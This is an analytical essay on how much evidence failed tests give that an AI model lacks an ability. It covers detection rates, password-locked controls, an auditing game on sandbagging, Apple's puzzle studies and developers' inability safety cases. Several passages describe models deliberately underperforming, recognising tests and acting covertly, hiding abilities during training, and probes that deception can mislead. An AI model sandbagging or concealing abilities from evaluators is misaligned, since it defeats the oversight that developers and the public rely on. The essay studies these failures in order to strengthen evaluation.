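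Drug researchers can also include both an established drug and a placebo in the same trial. Testers of AI models could likewise run their procedure on a model that certainly lacks the ability. If that model succeeds, the procedure is probably supplying the ability, for example by giving hints in the prompt or by training the model.

### How the detection rate limits severity

Suppose that an inability claim is false, so some method within its scope would raise the model's success rate above p1. The testers use their own method and make n attempts. With probability 1 − s, their method does not bring out the ability, and in the worst case every attempt fails. With probability s, it does bring out the ability, and in the worst case the success rate is only just above p1. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − (1 − p1)^n, as in the binomial formula. Multiplying the two probabilities gives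 the chance that the testers see any success at all, which limits the severity of a run of n failures:

SEV ≤ s × (1 − (1 − p1)^n)

This formula applies Mayo and Spanos's definition of severity to a test that can miss an ability because the method is poor or the model is unlucky. They do not give the formula themselves. The severity may be lower still if the attempts resemble one another.

With s = 0.6, p1 = 0.05 and n = 59, the limit is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, whereas the binomial formula alone gives 0.95. Out of 100 models that have the ability, about 43 would fail all 59 attempts. Of these, 40 would fail because the method did not bring out the ability, and three through bad luck. More attempts could reveal the ability only in those three. The table shows the limit for a threshold of 0.05.

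| Detection rate s | 10 failures | 59 failures | 299 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The severity never exceeds the detection rate s, so testers need s above 0.95 to reach a severity of 0.95. They need 59 failures in a row if s is 1, 76 if it is 0.97, and 89 if it is 0.96.

To treat s as a probability for one particular model, we have to assume that the model is a random member of a class of models with the ability. Without that assumption, a given method either brings out the model's ability or does not, so in the strictest worst case the severity is zero. The assumption fits Mayo's approach, in which error probabilities describe how often a procedure would mislead us if we used it repeatedly. But someone has to choose the class. A method might find the ability in nine out of ten models from one developer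 and three out of ten from another. The average of the two rates depends on how many models from each developer the testers include, so Dale's problem of weighting the possibilities arises again.

Testers can raise s by combining methods, but it's hard to predict by how much. If two methods each have a detection rate of 0.6 and their misses are independent, at least one of them will find the ability in 84% of able models. If both miss it in the same models, the combined rate is still 0.6. Testers can estimate the combined rate by running both methods on every control and calculating the fraction of controls in which at least one succeeds.

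### How many controls it takes

Estimating s takes the same arithmetic as estimating a model's success rate, with each control counting as one attempt. If a method finds the ability in ten of ten controls, the result supports only s ≥ 0.74 with 95% confidence, because a method with a detection rate of 0.74 would do that 5% of the time. If the method misses one of the ten, the lower limit drops to 0.61. To support s ≥ 0.95, it has to find the ability in 59 of 59 controls, 92 of 93, or 122 of 124.

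A tester who catches all ten controls and then sees 59 failures from the new model can therefore claim a severity of about 0.71 for the threshold of 0.05. This is much better than with no controls, but well below the 0.95 that the 59 failures alone seem to give.

Few evaluators could find 59 suitable controls. Like several attempts with one prompt, several versions of one model are not independent, because a method that works on one version will probably work on the others. Running the test repeatedly on a single control shows how reliably the method works on that control, but does not increase the number of controls.

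The detection rate also depends on how long the testers persist. If they know that a control has the ability, they may keep adjusting the prompt until the control shows it, whereas they might give up on an unfamiliar model after a week. The rate measured on the controls would then be too high. To avoid this, someone else can mix the controls with models that lack the ability and not tell the testers which is which.

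### Abilities just past the threshold

The choice of controls matters as much as their number. A model that succeeds nine times in ten is much easier to catch than one that succeeds one time in fifteen, though both have success rates above a threshold of 0.05. If all the controls are highly capable, the testers will overestimate their chance of catching a model that barely has the ability.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place AI systems on a single scale of danger and assume that evaluators have tests for different levels. A test can detect a level only if the system's true level is at least that high, and even then it may miss it. The evaluators estimate the system's danger as the highest level that any test detects. The test sensitivity, r(y), describes how good the tests are at each level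 y.

Suppose that the danger threshold is y* and the system's true level is higher, at y_t. Only the tests between y* and y_t can reveal that the system has crossed the threshold, since tests below y* indicate a lower level of danger and tests above y_t always fail. If A is the area under the sensitivity function between y* and y_t, then:

P(detecting the crossing) = 1 − e^(−A)

When a system has only just passed the threshold and become dangerous, A is close to zero and so is the chance of detection. That chance rises as the system moves further past the threshold.

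Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold of 5, and two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. They stress that the numbers are purely illustrative. Constant sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the results they report and give these chances of detection:

| Distance past the threshold | Sensitive tests | Less sensitive tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
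| 1 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.78 |
| 5 | over 0.999 | 0.92 |

If evaluators have few tests for higher levels of danger, they may never notice that a model has crossed the threshold. When sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance that the less sensitive set of tests misses the crossing rises from just under 10% to 40%. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested range, the chance is over 80% for both sets. Good results from tests below the threshold do not reduce this risk.

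In their model, the claim "this system has not passed level 5" passes with a severity of zero, because the tests would almost certainly miss a system at 5.001. If the sensitive tests detect nothing beyond level 5, the claim "this system has not passed level 6.5" passes with a severity of 0.95. With the less sensitive tests, the same severity would require a margin of 6, which would put the claim past the end of the scale. George's scales had the same kind of limit.

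Testers who want to support an inability claim with a threshold of 0.05 should therefore look for controls that succeed perhaps 6–10% of the time. Smaller or older models might work, but confirming that a control's success rate is in this range would take many runs with the best known method.

Bova and colleagues simplify a good deal. They place dangers on a single scale, which real dangers do not fit, and their basic model has no false positives. They also admit that test sensitivity will usually be hard to measure accurately. One reason they give for why sensitivity might fall at higher levels of danger is that AI systems could have an incentive to underperform.

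### Models trained to hide an ability

Testers have found few models whose abilities are hard to bring out and that could serve as controls, so researchers have made their own. They train models to hide an ability that the researchers can switch back on. Because they know how well each model can perform, they can measure how much of that performance a method recovers without the switch.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* for four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. The models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. Training on good worked examples brought the score close to the hidden level on every task except explaining faults in code. When the answers were long, a single example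 often recovered most of the performance, but the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

Training on answers from a weaker model worked less well. The trained models scored higher than the weaker model but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many examples they were given. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens conclusions from evaluations in which developers train a new model on its predecessor's answers.

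They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no worked examples because it rewards the model's own good answers. This recovered most of the performance on the two coding tasks, but only if the model's visible performance was good enough to start with. In mathematics, the models began so badly that they produced few correct solutions for the training to reward. This seriously limits the method's use for inability claims, because testers want to make those claims about models that never succeed at a task.

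The UK AI Security Institute carried out a more realistic exercise, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability. A blue team had to identify those two without knowing how many there were. One of them, Cedar, underperformed on a wide range of tasks, while the other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. The red team gave two of the three harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the blue team.

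The blue team first had 160 person-hours and was not allowed to train the models. It flagged Oak and all three harmless models and declared only Cedar safe to deploy, so it classified one of the five models correctly. It then had 80 more hours and was allowed to train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model but missed Oak, so it classified two of the five correctly. The table shows how the main methods changed the models' scores, including in tests that the teams ran together after the game.

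| Method | Cedar | Oak, on hacking challenges | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range of prompts | Small gains | 8 points | Gains often as large as Cedar's |
| Training on one correct solution to the same task | Full recovery | 35 points | Up to 10 points on most tasks |
| Training on a solution to a different task | Large gains from most tasks | Almost none | 10 points in one case |
| Training to stop refusals | None | None | None |

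Training on one solution was the only method that fully recovered both hidden abilities. The results also depended on persistence, because the blue team ran out of time before it could try this method on Oak's hacking challenges, and the 35-point gain came from the later analysis. The procedure as the blue team carried it out therefore found the hidden ability in one of two models, while an idealised version found it in both. Taylor and colleagues say that successes after the game are not strong evidence that the blue team could have won.

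Even the better result, two out of two, supports only a detection rate of s ≥ 0.22 with 95% confidence. An earlier trial game had two more models that hid an ability, and four out of four would support s ≥ 0.47. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from ten models and one blue team. Cedar and Oak also came from the same original model, Llama 3.3 70B, so they count as fewer than two independent controls.

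Oak's results agree with an earlier finding by Greenblatt and colleagues, who could train a model on one category of mathematics problems and recover its performance on the others, provided the model was hiding its ability in all of them. Training on a subject in which the model was not hiding its ability was not very effective. Testers therefore need a correct solution to the kind of task on which they suspect the model is underperforming. If they are testing whether a model can do something that no human has done, they may not have one.

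Researchers disagree about whether training a model not to refuse can reveal a hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues cite *The Elicitation Game* (2025) as one of several studies in which this worked, but it failed on both Cedar and Oak. They suggest that earlier researchers often used training data much closer to the test tasks. They also cite *The Elicitation Game* in support of training on a few worked examples, so the studies agree about that method.

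The same training also improved harmless models. Taylor and colleagues found that it raised Oak's score by 35 points, whereas switching the hidden ability back on raised it by only 13. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves. Training is therefore a poor way to find out whether a model was hiding something. This problem matters less for an inability claim, which rests on the model still failing after training.

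Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, intervened directly inside four open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activity of the models' attention heads, components that combine information from different parts of a text, while the models answered exam questions honestly and while they underperformed. When the models underperformed, heads that normally worked in groups were less closely connected. The researchers then switched off the small share of heads that had lost the most connections.

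This improved the underperforming models' scores by more than switching off randomly chosen heads did on average. The advantage held for all four models and all four ways of grouping the heads. The models lost at most 1.25 points when answering honestly. These results are encouraging, but the method beat only the average of the random choices, and the gain varied by model. Testers also need recordings of the model both with and without the underperformance, which would be hard to get for a model that might be underperforming in every test.

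### Whether the controls resemble the model under test

A detection rate applies to a new model only if the controls' abilities are about as hard to bring out as the new model's. Artificially hidden abilities may be easier to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this by training small models on a toy task. Some models learned to hide an ability after acquiring it, while others hid it from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many examples before showing the ability, though the number was still small.

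Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that their models had practised the hidden task more than an ordinary model would have, which may make the ability easier to recover. Taylor and colleagues add that a model which underperforms for reasons of its own might adapt to attempts to bring out its abilities. So a method that recovers the ability from every artificial control could still miss it in a model that learned to hide it in some other way. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that success on controls that are easy to unlock is little evidence that a method will work on more capable models.

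Artificial controls could also be harder to detect than real cases of underperformance in one respect. Taylor and colleagues trained Cedar and Oak to underperform automatically, but a model that had to work out when and how to underperform might do so in its written reasoning, where testers could read it. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that current models probably could not underperform undetectably without special training, but they could give no strong assurance of this.

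Controls that hide their ability are also a poor match for a model that is hiding nothing. An ordinary model may fail because it lacks a debugger or runs out of tokens, and testers cannot use such controls to learn how often their method would miss an ability for those reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their models do not measure what better tools might add. Measuring that would require controls that failed with weaker tools and later succeeded with better ones. GPT-4 Turbo did so on buffer overflows, so it would be a good control for testers who want to know whether their harness is adequate.

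### Models that recognise a test

To underperform strategically, a model must recognise that it is being tested and do worse as a result. Researchers have much better evidence that models can recognise tests than that they deliberately do worse on them.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced language models can often tell when they are being evaluated. The benchmark measures how reliably each model does this and how easy each set of tests is to recognise. Li and colleagues also found that a prompt chosen because it drew out this skill well in one model could do no better than chance in another. The detection rate therefore failed to transfer between models, even though they were not trained to hide anything.

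A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which researchers altered models' reasoning about whether they were in a test. The models behaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and less often when they introduced it. This is strong evidence that recognising a test affects how safe a model appears, but only indirect evidence about ability, because behaving well in a test is different from pretending to be unable to do something.

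Niyigaba and colleagues cite earlier work in which models deliberately underperformed in controlled settings without being told to. Training may not solve this problem. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that a model may conceal its abilities during reinforcement learning if it recognises that the training is meant to bring them out.

Testers can look directly for deliberate underperformance. The blue team in the auditing game used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to look for signs of deception. The probes gave consistently high readings for Cedar, but they also reacted to a harmless model that overused double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Taylor and colleagues consider probes promising but easy to mislead. Testers can also use Li and colleagues' benchmark to choose tests that models are less likely to recognise.

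If testers cannot rule out deliberate underperformance, a high detection rate on ordinary controls is not enough to show that their test would have caught the ability. Suppose their method finds the ability in 57 of 60 models that just needed a better prompt, but in only 3 of 10 models that hide it. An inability claim could be false for either reason, so the test's severity is limited by the lower rate, about 0.3, not the overall rate of 0.86. The testers can still make the narrower claim that the model cannot do the task unless it is underperforming on purpose, and state that condition alongside the budget and the threshold.

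## How do published claims of inability fare by this standard?

Claims that a model cannot do a task come from researchers who study the limits of AI and from developers who argue that a model is safe to release. An error by the researchers gives readers a false picture of the technology, while an error by the developers may let a dangerous model reach the public. We can ask exactly what each group claims, which errors its tests would probably have revealed, and what weaker claim its results support.

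### Apple's puzzle experiments

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a claim about reasoning models that soon drew coverage in The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that the accuracy of these models collapses once a problem becomes complex enough. They used four puzzles whose size, N, they could increase while keeping the rules almost the same:

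- Tower of Hanoi: move N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 255 for 8 disks and 1,023 for 10.
- Checker Jumping: swap N red and N blue checkers along a line with one empty space, in at least (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
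- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of N blocks into a given order.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without extended reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They sampled 25 answers for each puzzle at each size, allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens, and gave them no tools. The models had to write out every move. Software checked the list, and a single illegal move failed the attempt.

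On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to roughly zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, most failed starting at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Once they collapsed, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt barely helped on Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping.

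Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". This claim about a construct, reasoning, is based on written lists of moves for four puzzles. They specify no threshold success rate and no limit on prompts or tools. They acknowledge that the puzzles represent a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

Bad luck is not a plausible alternative explanation for the failures on the largest puzzles. If all 25 attempts at one size fail, the claim "p ≤ 0.11" passes with a severity of 0.95, and a single success would raise the limit only to 0.18. The remaining alternative explanations are the prompt and the format, which were the same in all 25 attempts.

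### Puzzles that nobody could solve

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, noticed that some of the Apple team's River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, give the general rule that N pairs can cross in a boat that holds k people exactly when k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The Apple team used a boat for two with two or three pairs and a boat for three with larger groups, so only the puzzles with five or fewer pairs had a solution.

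A model that could solve every solvable puzzle of this kind would still have failed all the impossible ones. There was no chance of a result less favourable to the inability claim, so the severity was zero whether the researchers sampled 25 answers or 25,000. Lawsen adds that models received zeros for correctly recognising that a puzzle had no solution, but does not say how often this happened.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs, explaining that these sizes need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the puzzle. They argue that their main finding stands because most of the models were already failing at three pairs. They are right that the impossible puzzles do not invalidate the results on the solvable ones, but those results need separate scrutiny.

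### Answers that may be too long

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results might reflect limits on answer length. Lawsen first assumed that models would write out the full list of moves again at every step, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at seven or eight disks. Commenters pointed out that the models did not do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. At about ten tokens per move, a complete solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks, which is within the limit, but about 82,000 for 13. Failures at 13 or more disks are therefore no better evidence of inability than failures on the impossible river crossings. The Apple team has since removed those sizes too.

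The token limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where a solution takes about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models were cutting their answers short. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. An attempt that ends this way resembles a refusal, and Harding and Sharadin's protocol would discard it.

The Apple team's records show where each list of moves first went wrong, which helps to test this explanation. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within the first hundred or so of 1,023, and with eight disks, around move 40 of 255. An illegal move is a mistake, not a decision to keep the answer short, so early stopping could explain only the attempts in which every move was legal until the model stopped.

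Lawsen then asked several models for a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits to running too few trials for a strong statistical conclusion. The result is evidence against the claim that these models cannot express a general solution to the puzzle, but not against the claim that they cannot write out 1,023 correct moves. The program is also a standard exercise that was probably in the models' training data.

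Shojaee and colleagues defend not allowing tools by comparing their test to a mathematics exam that requires students to integrate by hand, because the teacher wants to know what the students understand and not what their software can do. This is a fair defence if the claim is only about working without tools. But they also ask how a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could write complex code. Lawsen's small test suggests that, for this puzzle at least, a model can write the program even when it cannot reliably carry out the steps.

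### Small errors over many moves

A long list of moves gives a model many chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight, and about once in 30,000 attempts with ten. A graph of these results would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model is as accurate on the hundredth move as on the first.

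Shojaee and colleagues tested whether such errors came from the randomness in how a model chooses its words. With the randomness turned off, DeepSeek-R1 failed at roughly the same sizes, and its score with eight disks fell from 18.2% to zero. This is good evidence that random word choice was not the main cause, because the test would probably have revealed the problem if it had been. The model could still have some small chance of going wrong at each move for other reasons.

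"The Illusion of Thinking" also reports signs that the models were inconsistent. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. With a constant error rate of 1% per move, about 40% of attempts would go wrong within the first 50 moves and about 37% would get past move 100. It is therefore unsurprising that single attempts differ this much, although a constant rate would not so easily explain a difference between the averages of 25 attempts.

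A constant error rate would contradict the claim that reasoning breaks down beyond some level of complexity. It would mean that the model can still reason but is too unreliable to make several hundred moves without a mistake. That limitation matters to anyone who wants to use such a model for long tasks, but it suggests a different remedy than a breakdown in reasoning would.

### Later tests on solvable puzzles

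Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river crossings, with ten attempts at each size and prompts close to Apple's. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work and almost any mistake ruins the attempt. So the number of moves is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

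Gemini also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the 11-move puzzle that most of Apple's models had failed. Its success serves as a kind of positive control, which strengthens the evidence that Apple's models did poorly because of their own limitations. However, one success in one trial supports only a detection rate of at least 0.05. Gemini's success also shows that the failures do not apply to advanced reasoning models in general.

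The results for Tower of Hanoi were much closer to Apple's. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues divided the task into short stages, in which the model gave only the next few moves from the current position. In another version, two copies of the model took turns. Su, Marques and colleagues (*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, 2025) instead had models make one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and displayed the new position.

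| Test | Models | Task format | Attempts per size | Tower of Hanoi result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini | Full list in one answer | 25 | Collapse began at seven or eight disks |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, one copy | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A few moves at a time | 10 | Consistent failure from about eight disks |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, two copies | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A few moves each in turn | 10 | Trouble from four disks |
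| Su and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.1 | One move at a time with a tool | 1 | Collapse at fewer disks than with a full list |

The models in these experiments still failed when each answer was short, which is good evidence that the length of the answer was not the only problem. Both teams also found that models kept returning to positions they had already reached. In the experiments with the tool, Claude and DeepSeek repeated earlier sequences even though they had their full history of moves.

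The evidence from the tool is weak because Su and colleagues made only one run per size, and one failure supports with severity 0.95 only the claim that the success rate is at most 95%. They connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to the tool but not DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. They also note that they did not try majority voting over several answers, which could change the results.

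Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did use voting. Their system, MAKER, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. It asks a model for one move at a time and puts the same question several times. It accepts a move only when one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and it throws away answers whose format suggests that the model was confused. If the right answer comes up with probability p and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), then:

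P(the vote picks the right move) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote picks the wrong move about one time in a million, and the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is about 34%. With k = 4, that chance is about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without extended reasoning were good enough.

A language model can therefore take part in a very long solution if the system around it catches its mistakes. It would have been wrong to infer from Apple's results that no harness could get a language model through more than a few hundred moves. But Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance how to divide the task, and they describe their work as a test of execution. MAKER is also an elaborate harness, and Harding and Sharadin might count it as a new model. Its success does not show that any of the models Apple tested could have planned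 and written a long solution alone.

Meyerson and colleagues also claim that a single model working alone cannot solve the problem. For 20 disks this is almost trivially true, since the list of moves would take about ten million tokens and the models in Apple's test could write at most 64,000. The claim would be much stronger for ten disks, where the list fits easily.

### The claim that survives

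The Tower of Hanoi results are good evidence for a claim like this one:

> Given Apple's prompt, no tools and up to 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning writes a complete and correct solution for ten disks in one answer no more than 11% of the time.

The 11% figure assumes that all 25 attempts failed. The puzzle has a solution that fits within the limit, and a model that reliably had the ability would very probably have succeeded at least once. The model also failed when the prompt contained the algorithm, so lack of a method was probably not the cause. These checks don't show whether a very different prompt, further training or a week of expert effort would have helped.

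The evidence for the river crossings is similar for three to five pairs and worthless for six or more. In Blocks World, Lawsen found that the original prompt asked for the shortest solution, while the software accepted any correct one. A model that followed its instructions would therefore have worked on a much harder problem than the one the software marked. This mismatch could not be detected from the failures alone. The prompt in the revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves.

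This evidence is not a very severe test of Apple's broader conclusion about reasoning. A model that could reason well but made one clerical error every hundred moves would also have failed the large Tower of Hanoi puzzles. The test would probably not have distinguished such a model from one that could not reason, so the broader claim fails S-2.

The claim also applies only to models available in early 2025. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), which uses different puzzles, models released before late 2024 solved almost nothing. GPT-5.2 got 81 times as many right answers at its highest reasoning effort as with no reasoning. It must have gone from one correct answer to 81, since the best score of any model was 27.0% of 300 puzzles. At the highest setting, 35% of its requests also failed before returning an answer, because of timeouts or other connection errors. GPT-5.2 was right on about 42% of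 the puzzles for which it returned an answer. Counting the failed requests as evidence of inability would repeat, in a milder form, the mistake of scoring impossible river crossings.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers have more at stake than puzzle researchers when they claim that a model cannot do something. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe how a developer could argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, meaning, for example, that the probability is below 0.1% over the period of use. One of their four types is the inability argument, which must hold even if the system runs on unmonitored servers with a great deal of computing power. The standard version has six premises:

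- A red team has identified the strategies that users or the AI systems themselves could use to cause the harm.
- The team has designed proxy tasks, such that a system that cannot do these tasks cannot carry out the strategies either.
- The system fails the proxy tasks even after further training on them.
- Further training reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks require.
- The system will remain unable to do the tasks as it learns or as people modify it during the period of use.
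- The red team is about as good as the users and the AI systems at finding harmful strategies.

Only the third premise is a null result. The others explain why that result should count as evidence about real-world harm. If the argument is wrong, at least one premise is false, so the severity of the whole argument depends on how well the developer has tested the weakest premise. Thousands of failed attempts at a proxy task do not help if a harmful strategy can avoid the task.

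Clymer and colleagues call training on worked examples the gold standard for bringing out abilities. They regard failure after such training as strong evidence of inability, at least for the strategies that the examples represent. This limit fits the later auditing game, where training on one kind of task had almost no effect on Oak's hidden hacking ability. Clymer and colleagues consider failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence of inability, which agrees with Greenblatt and colleagues' experience of training models that rarely succeeded at the start.

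They consider the sixth premise especially hard to justify, because a red team will probably not find the best harness for any task. They suggest that the developer could either argue that harnesses are unlikely to improve enough to make the model dangerous, or monitor progress and reassess the model when better harnesses appear.

The argument that harnesses won't improve enough depends on a margin of safety, the distance between the level of ability the tests rule out and the level at which serious harm becomes possible. George's scales cannot rule out a gain of a thousandth of a pound, but this does not matter to a doctor who worries only about gains of ten pounds. Similarly, a developer does not need tests that detect every trace of an ability if the model falls far enough short of the dangerous level.

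It is hard to decide how far below a dangerous score a model must fall. GPT-4 Turbo originally scored 5% on buffer overflows. A developer who thought the model would become dangerous at 50% would have seen a tenfold margin, but the Naptime harness would have eliminated it. A margin is reassuring only if it is larger than the improvement that better prompts, tools and budgets could plausibly bring. The best evidence of that improvement is how much they have helped similar models on similar tasks.

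Developers also use the margin to cover the time between tests. Barnett and Thiergart describe a "safety buffer" in early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies. The developer looks for weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and assumes further development is safe if it doesn't find them. Barnett and Thiergart think this assumption has little support. The gap between the two kinds of ability could be smaller than the developer expects, or both could appear together, for example because a new harness improves both at once.

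A single margin may therefore have to cover both a test harness that understates what the model can do and later improvements in the developer's models. If a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a human 40 hours, and tests rule out tasks longer than 10 hours, the margin is fourfold. If a better harness would double the length of task the model can complete, only a twofold margin remains for the improved models the developer will build before the next test.

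### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case claiming that their model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., April 2026) examines that case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, with little contact with DeepMind.

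The DeepMind researchers argue that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is roughly the ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances. They present tests on simplified stand-in tasks as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

A claim that a model lacks at least one of two abilities is easier to test severely, because it is false only if the model has both. If the two sets of tests miss independently of each other, the severity can be higher than either detection rate, as when testers combine two methods. Independence is doubtful, because a model with good situational awareness might recognise both sets as tests and underperform on both. Both sets would then be most likely to miss together in the kind of model that the claim is meant to exclude.

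Barrett and colleagues concluded that the results provide moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed and did not reliably show the particular kinds of situational awareness DeepMind measured. The results provide only weak support for the claim that the model lacks these abilities to a degree that would matter in real use. The reviewers did not assign probabilities because these would have been highly subjective and because several of the tests overlap.

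Many of the reviewers' objections concern what exactly DeepMind is claiming. The case does not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which includes losses above $1 billion from a single incident. It also does not specify whether "the model" includes a harness, long-term memory and access to tools. It covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Without these details, nobody can judge whether the tests covered the conditions of use.

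The reviewers also dispute the premise that a model needs exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. DeepMind's researchers reason that ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company. The reviewers reply by citing two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 an erroneous software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

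CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss would not meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. Both accidents show that a single change can cause enormous damage after passing ordinary checks. They do not show that a schemer could succeed without stealth, because nobody involved was hiding a goal. A model with hidden goals might exploit the same weakness in oversight, and DeepMind's tests could not reveal this because they measure only the model.

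The reviewers count the lack of proof that the model was not sandbagging as a gap in the case. Severe testing requires less than proof. DeepMind would only need to show that its methods usually expose sandbagging in models known to do it, and that the same methods found none in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even this would be hard to show, given how poorly the blue team did in the auditing game.

Barrett and colleagues tried to show that the system was not safe, which they consider a good way to counter the bias of people who write their own safety cases. They held the case to the standards appropriate for deciding whether to deploy a model, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for that purpose or published it as research. They praise DeepMind for releasing the tests and for stating some objections to its own argument. This openness also let outsiders find the weak premises, which they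 could not have done if DeepMind had only stated that the model was safe.

### "Has not reached" and "cannot rule out"

Developers also make shorter statements about whether a model has crossed a threshold set in their safety policies. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks.

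OpenAI's statement means that the claim "Astra is below the critical level" had not passed a test severe enough for OpenAI to rely on it. The statement would be correct even if Astra was well below that level, so it is not a claim that Astra had the ability. This is the situation described earlier, in which neither a claim nor its denial passes.

Anthropic's finding could mean that the tests did not show Opus 5.5 crossing the threshold, which is a null result, or that the model cannot provide this kind of help, which is an inability claim and needs much more support. The difference between the two companies' statements could also come from the subject. Software can check whether a model has broken into a test system, but nobody can safely check a new weapon by making it, so evaluators have to rely more on proxies.

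The wording of a policy affects how much developers gain from testing well. If a developer must add safeguards unless it can rule out a dangerous ability, a better test might spare it the expense. If it must add them only once tests have shown the ability, a weak test saves it money. The first kind of policy puts the burden of proof on whoever claims inability, as the weak severity principle requires, but it will sometimes restrict harmless models.

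### Whether tests can set an upper bound

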